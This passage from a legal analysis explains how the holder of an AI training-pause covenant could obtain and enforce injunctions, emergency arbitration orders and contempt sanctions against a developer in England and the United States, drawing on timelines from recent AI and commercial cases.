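The states and the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that general laws against deception, unfairness or nuisance forbid a particular kind of AI development, but the holder of a pause contract only has to show that the developer promised not to start a training run above a threshold and then started one. An agreed threshold also makes it easy to satisfy Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids.

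A contract can also prevent a dispute over whether a case belongs in state or federal court, like the one between Florida and OpenAI. Florida is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI had to argue that the claim depended on federal law. A private holder faces another risk, because a defendant can often remove a large claim between citizens of different states from state to federal court. A developer incorporated in Delaware generally cannot do this when the holder sues there. But in Encompass v Stone Mansion (2018), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware allowed a defendant to remove a case from its home state's court because the defendant had not yet been formally served. The covenant should therefore state that the developer gives up any right to remove a case.

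Another useful term is an immediate standstill, under which the developer would agree to suspend any disputed run for 14 days as soon as the holder gave written notice with supporting evidence. The holder could then ask a judge to enforce the suspension without first proving that the run was above the threshold. To discourage false alarms, the holder could agree to pay part of the developer's costs if an expert found that the run was permitted.

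State attorneys general can often demand documents before they sue. Contract law gives the holder of a pause covenant no such power, so the holder has to rely on its inspection right or a whistleblower. Contract law also does not remove the antitrust objection to a covenant between rivals, and outside Delaware the holder usually still has to prove irreparable harm.

### Rulings in three other AI cases

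#### Musk v OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in federal court in August 2024 over its plan to become a for-profit company. On 29 November he asked for an interim order to stop the change. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it 95 days later, on 4 March 2025, but offered an early trial. Musk relied largely on emails and the company's early statements about its mission, and the judge considered it a toss-up whether these gave him an enforceable right.

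OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025, but the trial in Musk's suit did not begin until late April 2026. In May a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and ruled for OpenAI.

The holder of a signed covenant would avoid the question that made Musk's request for an interim order so difficult. But delay would harm it just as much. OpenAI had already made the change Musk wanted to prevent by the time of the trial, and a developer might likewise have trained its model by then.

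#### iyO v OpenAI

iyO, a start-up developing a computer worn in the ear, was much quicker. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a hardware company founded by the designer Jony Ive. iyO sued for trademark infringement on 9 June, and on 20 June a federal judge in San Francisco granted a temporary restraining order against using the io name for similar products. OpenAI took down its announcement. The federal appeals court upheld the order in December.

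The order took only 11 days, but it placed little burden on OpenAI, which could go on designing its device under another name. A judge asked to halt a training run would want better evidence and might take longer.

#### xAI v Ellison

In the third case, an AI company was the one seeking an urgent order. A Minnesota law against technology that makes fake nude images of real people was due to take effect on 1 August 2026. On 29 July, xAI, the maker of Grok, asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. The judge, Frank (2026), refused a restraining order two days later. He thought xAI's wait of almost three months after the governor signed the law suggested that the harm was not immediate. He told both sides to try to agree to leave matters as they were. They failed, so he set a hearing for 19 August, 21 days after xAI applied.

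A party seeking to enforce a pause would probably get the same answer if it waited as long. With a standstill clause, the parties would already have agreed to the kind of temporary truce that xAI and Minnesota could not negotiate in two days.

### A timetable for the holder

The holder can save time by preparing before any breach. It can draft a claim, choose an expert who understands training logs, and arrange money for the undertaking or bond. It could then apply to a court within two or three days of receiving good evidence.

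#### In England

A High Court judge can hear a truly urgent application on the day it is made, by telephone if necessary. The judge will usually want the developer to have at least informal notice. A holder that applies without any notice has to tell the judge about the points in the developer's favour, and the court can cancel the order if the holder leaves out something important. An order made without notice normally lasts only until a second hearing a week or two later, when the developer can oppose it.

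A contested interim hearing might take place two to six weeks after the application, depending on the amount of evidence. The holder can ask for an early trial at the same time. Under Gore v Geox (2008), the court considers whether there is a good reason for speed, whether an early trial would disrupt other cases, and whether it would be unfair to the other side. A covenant that expires in months is a good reason for speed. A simple trial could then take place in two to four months, whereas an ordinary commercial case often takes more than a year. A normal appeal might add another year, although the Court of Appeal ruled within a day in Araci v Fallon.

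#### In the United States

A federal judge can also grant a temporary restraining order on the day of the application. If the developer had no notice, the order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the developer agrees. Without that agreement, the holder has about four weeks to win a preliminary injunction. That is possible on a timetable like the one in xAI's case, but the decision in Musk's case took longer.

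An emergency motion does not guarantee a quick decision. In an unrelated Florida suit, a claimant filed one on 5 June 2026 and asked for a ruling without a hearing. In its *Order on the Verified Emergency Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2026), Florida's Sixth Judicial Circuit Court refused and told him to arrange a hearing with notice to everyone.

Delaware's Court of Chancery is the safest choice for an early trial. It will speed up a case if the claimant shows a plausible claim and a sufficient possibility of irreparable harm, which is much less than the claimant must prove to win. A trial in three to five months is realistic there, while an ordinary federal case might take two years or more to reach trial.

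#### Appeals

In both countries, an injunction normally stays in force during an appeal unless a judge suspends it, so the first decision often matters most. If the holder wins an interim order, the developer has to stay paused while it appeals. If the holder loses, the developer can keep training, and the holder needs an appeal court willing to act within days.

California makes an exception for injunctions that order someone to take action, which an appeal automatically suspends. An injunction that forbids something stays in force. A ban on training would therefore continue during an appeal, while an order to delete a finished model would probably be suspended until the appeal ended. The exception also matters to the nonprofits, because they sued in a California state court.

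#### Emergency arbitrators

The parties could agree to private arbitration instead of going to court. A full panel can take months to appoint, so the main arbitration institutions provide an emergency arbitrator to decide urgent requests until the panel is in place. Under its 2020 rules, the London Court of International Arbitration aims to appoint one within three days, and the arbitrator has 14 days to decide. The developer normally gets a chance to respond, but Singapore's 2025 rules also allow a holder to ask for a preliminary order without notice, and the arbitrator must consider that request within 24 hours of appointment.

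Arbitrators cannot punish disobedience themselves, but Britain's Arbitration Act 2025 partly solves this problem for arbitrations that begin on or after 1 August 2025. If the developer ignores an emergency arbitrator's order, the arbitrator can issue a peremptory order (a final demand with a deadline), which the High Court can enforce. Disobeying the High Court's order is contempt. The Act also confirms that a court can make certain supporting orders against people outside the arbitration, which could help a holder preserve training logs stored by a cloud provider.

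American courts have also enforced emergency arbitrators' decisions. In Yahoo v Microsoft (2013), Yahoo had paused the transfer of its search service in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's technology. An emergency arbitrator ordered Yahoo to continue the transfer, and a federal judge in New York confirmed the order.

Arbitration can still slow the holder down. In Gerald Metals v Timis (2016), the High Court held that it could not grant urgent relief if an emergency arbitrator could act in time. A holder that wants a same-day order should choose a court, or a contract that expressly allows both court action and arbitration.

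#### How far the training would have gone

A frontier run can be shorter than an ordinary lawsuit. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can manage in training. The developer would pass 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A run three and a half times that size would take about 100 days. Newer chips are several times faster, so a developer with the same number of them could finish in well under two months.

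The table assumes a 100-day run and a holder that goes to court on day 20. It applies the time each earlier case took, counting the English trial from the order for an early trial and the other court cases from the claim or application.

| Step | Example | Days taken | Progress of the run |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Urgent injunction, including an appeal | Araci v Fallon, England | 3 | 23% |
| Restraining order | iyO v OpenAI, US | 11 | 31% |
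| Emergency arbitrator's decision | London rules | 17 | 37% |
| Hearing on an interim order | xAI v Ellison, US | 21 | 41% |
| Early trial | Priyanka v Glory, England | 41 | 61% |
| Motion still undecided | Florida v OpenAI, US | 46 | 66% |
| Decision on an interim order | Musk v OpenAI, US | 95 | Finished |
| Date set for an early trial | Twitter v Musk, US | 97 | Finished |
| Judgment after trial | Martin Marietta v Vulcan, US | 144 | Finished |

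A restraining order or an emergency arbitrator could stop the run before it was half complete. An early English trial might also come in time, but the two American trials would come too late, even though Delaware's courts treated both as urgent. An American holder therefore needs either an interim order or the developer's promise to wait for the trial. If the holder learns of the run only on day 60, even an order that took 11 days, as iyO's did, would come when the model was already 71% trained.

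Because the developer could later resume from a saved copy, the order should also forbid it from continuing the run, sharing the saved copies or using them to train another model.

The developer could obey a court order almost immediately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an internal halt order. Stopping output differs from shutting down every chip in a training run, but a company with such a system would struggle to argue that it needed several days to comply, and a judge could reasonably give it an hour.

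### If the developer disobeys

#### Contempt in England

A holder that believes the developer has ignored an injunction can apply to have the developer punished for contempt. The holder has to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, so it needs an order that says clearly what counts as training. The fine for a company has no fixed limit.

The developer can be in contempt even if an engineer broke the court's order against company instructions. In Re Supply of Ready Mixed Concrete (No 2) (1994), local managers made agreements that a court order forbade, although their companies had told them not to. The House of Lords held the companies in contempt because the managers had been acting in the course of their employment. Directors can also be liable if they know of an order and wilfully fail to take reasonable steps to see that the company obeys it.

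If fines do not work, the court can appoint sequestrators, who take control of the company's assets until it complies. In 1984 the High Court fined the National Union of Mineworkers £200,000 over its strike and ordered sequestration when the union did not pay. The union had already moved millions of pounds abroad, and the sequestrators had to pursue the money through foreign courts. A court could more easily enforce an order against a developer with offices and bank accounts in London than against one whose only connection with England was the contract.

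#### Contempt in the United States

American judges distinguish civil contempt, which is meant to compensate the claimant or make the defendant obey, from criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience. A fine that grows each day until the developer stops training is usually civil. In 2023 a federal judge fined Twitter $350,000 for producing data three days late under a search warrant. The fine began at $50,000 and doubled daily. On the same scale, a developer that kept training would owe a total of more than $8 billion by the 18th day, enough to cancel the profit in the earlier example. A judge would probably stop doubling the fine long before then and find another way to compel obedience, but the calculation shows why a court order can deter a company that an agreed sum of $5 billion would not.

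Two Supreme Court decisions limit this power. In Taggart v Lorenzen (2019), the Court said that a judge should not hold a party in civil contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order forbade the party's conduct. A developer with a reasonable argument that reinforcement learning fell outside the order might therefore avoid a fine. In United Mine Workers v Bagwell (1994), a Virginia judge had set fines in advance for each breach of a detailed order during a strike. The Court held that $52 million of these fines were criminal, so the union was entitled to a jury trial. A holder should therefore ask for fines that the developer can stop by halting the run, rather than a fixed fine for each forbidden run.

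Large companies sometimes test the limits of court orders. In September 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. The order took effect in January 2024, and Apple responded by charging a commission of up to 27% on many of those purchases. In April 2025, 15 months after the order took effect, the judge held Apple in contempt and asked prosecutors to consider a criminal case. That delay was longer than the whole pause in the example covenant.

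To avoid a similar delay, the holder should ask the judge to set a date for reviewing the developer's weekly computation reports. Otherwise the developer could keep training for months while arguing over what it had done.

### When training moves abroad

An injunction binds a company wherever it acts, so a developer would still be bound if it moved the run to a data centre in another country. In Steele v Bulova (1952), the US Supreme Court allowed an order against a Texas resident who was selling fake Bulova watches in Mexico. English judges can likewise forbid a company under their jurisdiction from doing something overseas. If a San Francisco developer defied an injunction by training in the Gulf, a Californian judge could still fine it and imprison any executives within the court's reach.

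The order should also name any of the developer's subsidiaries over which the court has jurisdiction. In American federal courts, an injunction binds the company's officers, employees and agents, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. English courts can punish an outsider that knowingly defeats the purpose of an order, as the House of Lords held in Attorney General v Times Newspapers (1991). A cloud company that received the order and then lent the developer its chips would run a serious risk of punishment, at least if it had assets in the same country as the court.

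An injunction is harder to enforce against an independent foreign company that receives a partly trained model and finishes training it. The party that obtained the injunction may need help from a court where that company operates, and many courts are unwilling to enforce foreign injunctions. In Google v Equustek (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement in the United States because the order conflicted with an American statute that protects internet companies.

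An English injunction is also not easy to enforce in the United States. The state statutes that help a holder collect an English money judgment do not cover injunctions, so the holder would have to rely on comity, the respect that one country's courts may choose to show another's. English courts have traditionally enforced only money judgments from the United States. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, in force in the United Kingdom since July 2025, can cover a final injunction, but it excludes interim orders and the United States has not ratified it.

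Moving the training to another American state is less of a problem. The Constitution requires each state to give effect to another state's final judgment, including an injunction, although the enforcing state uses its own procedures. States are less clearly required to enforce a temporary order from another state. Florida would therefore probably depend on the Highlands County court to punish OpenAI for disobeying a temporary order, even if the training took place in Texas.

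A holder should sue where the developer has its headquarters, most of its money and the people who can stop the run, even if the chips are elsewhere. If English law governs the covenant and the developer is Californian, the contract should also let the holder ask an American court for an interim order. The holder could then get the run halted in California while the English court decided the rest of the case.
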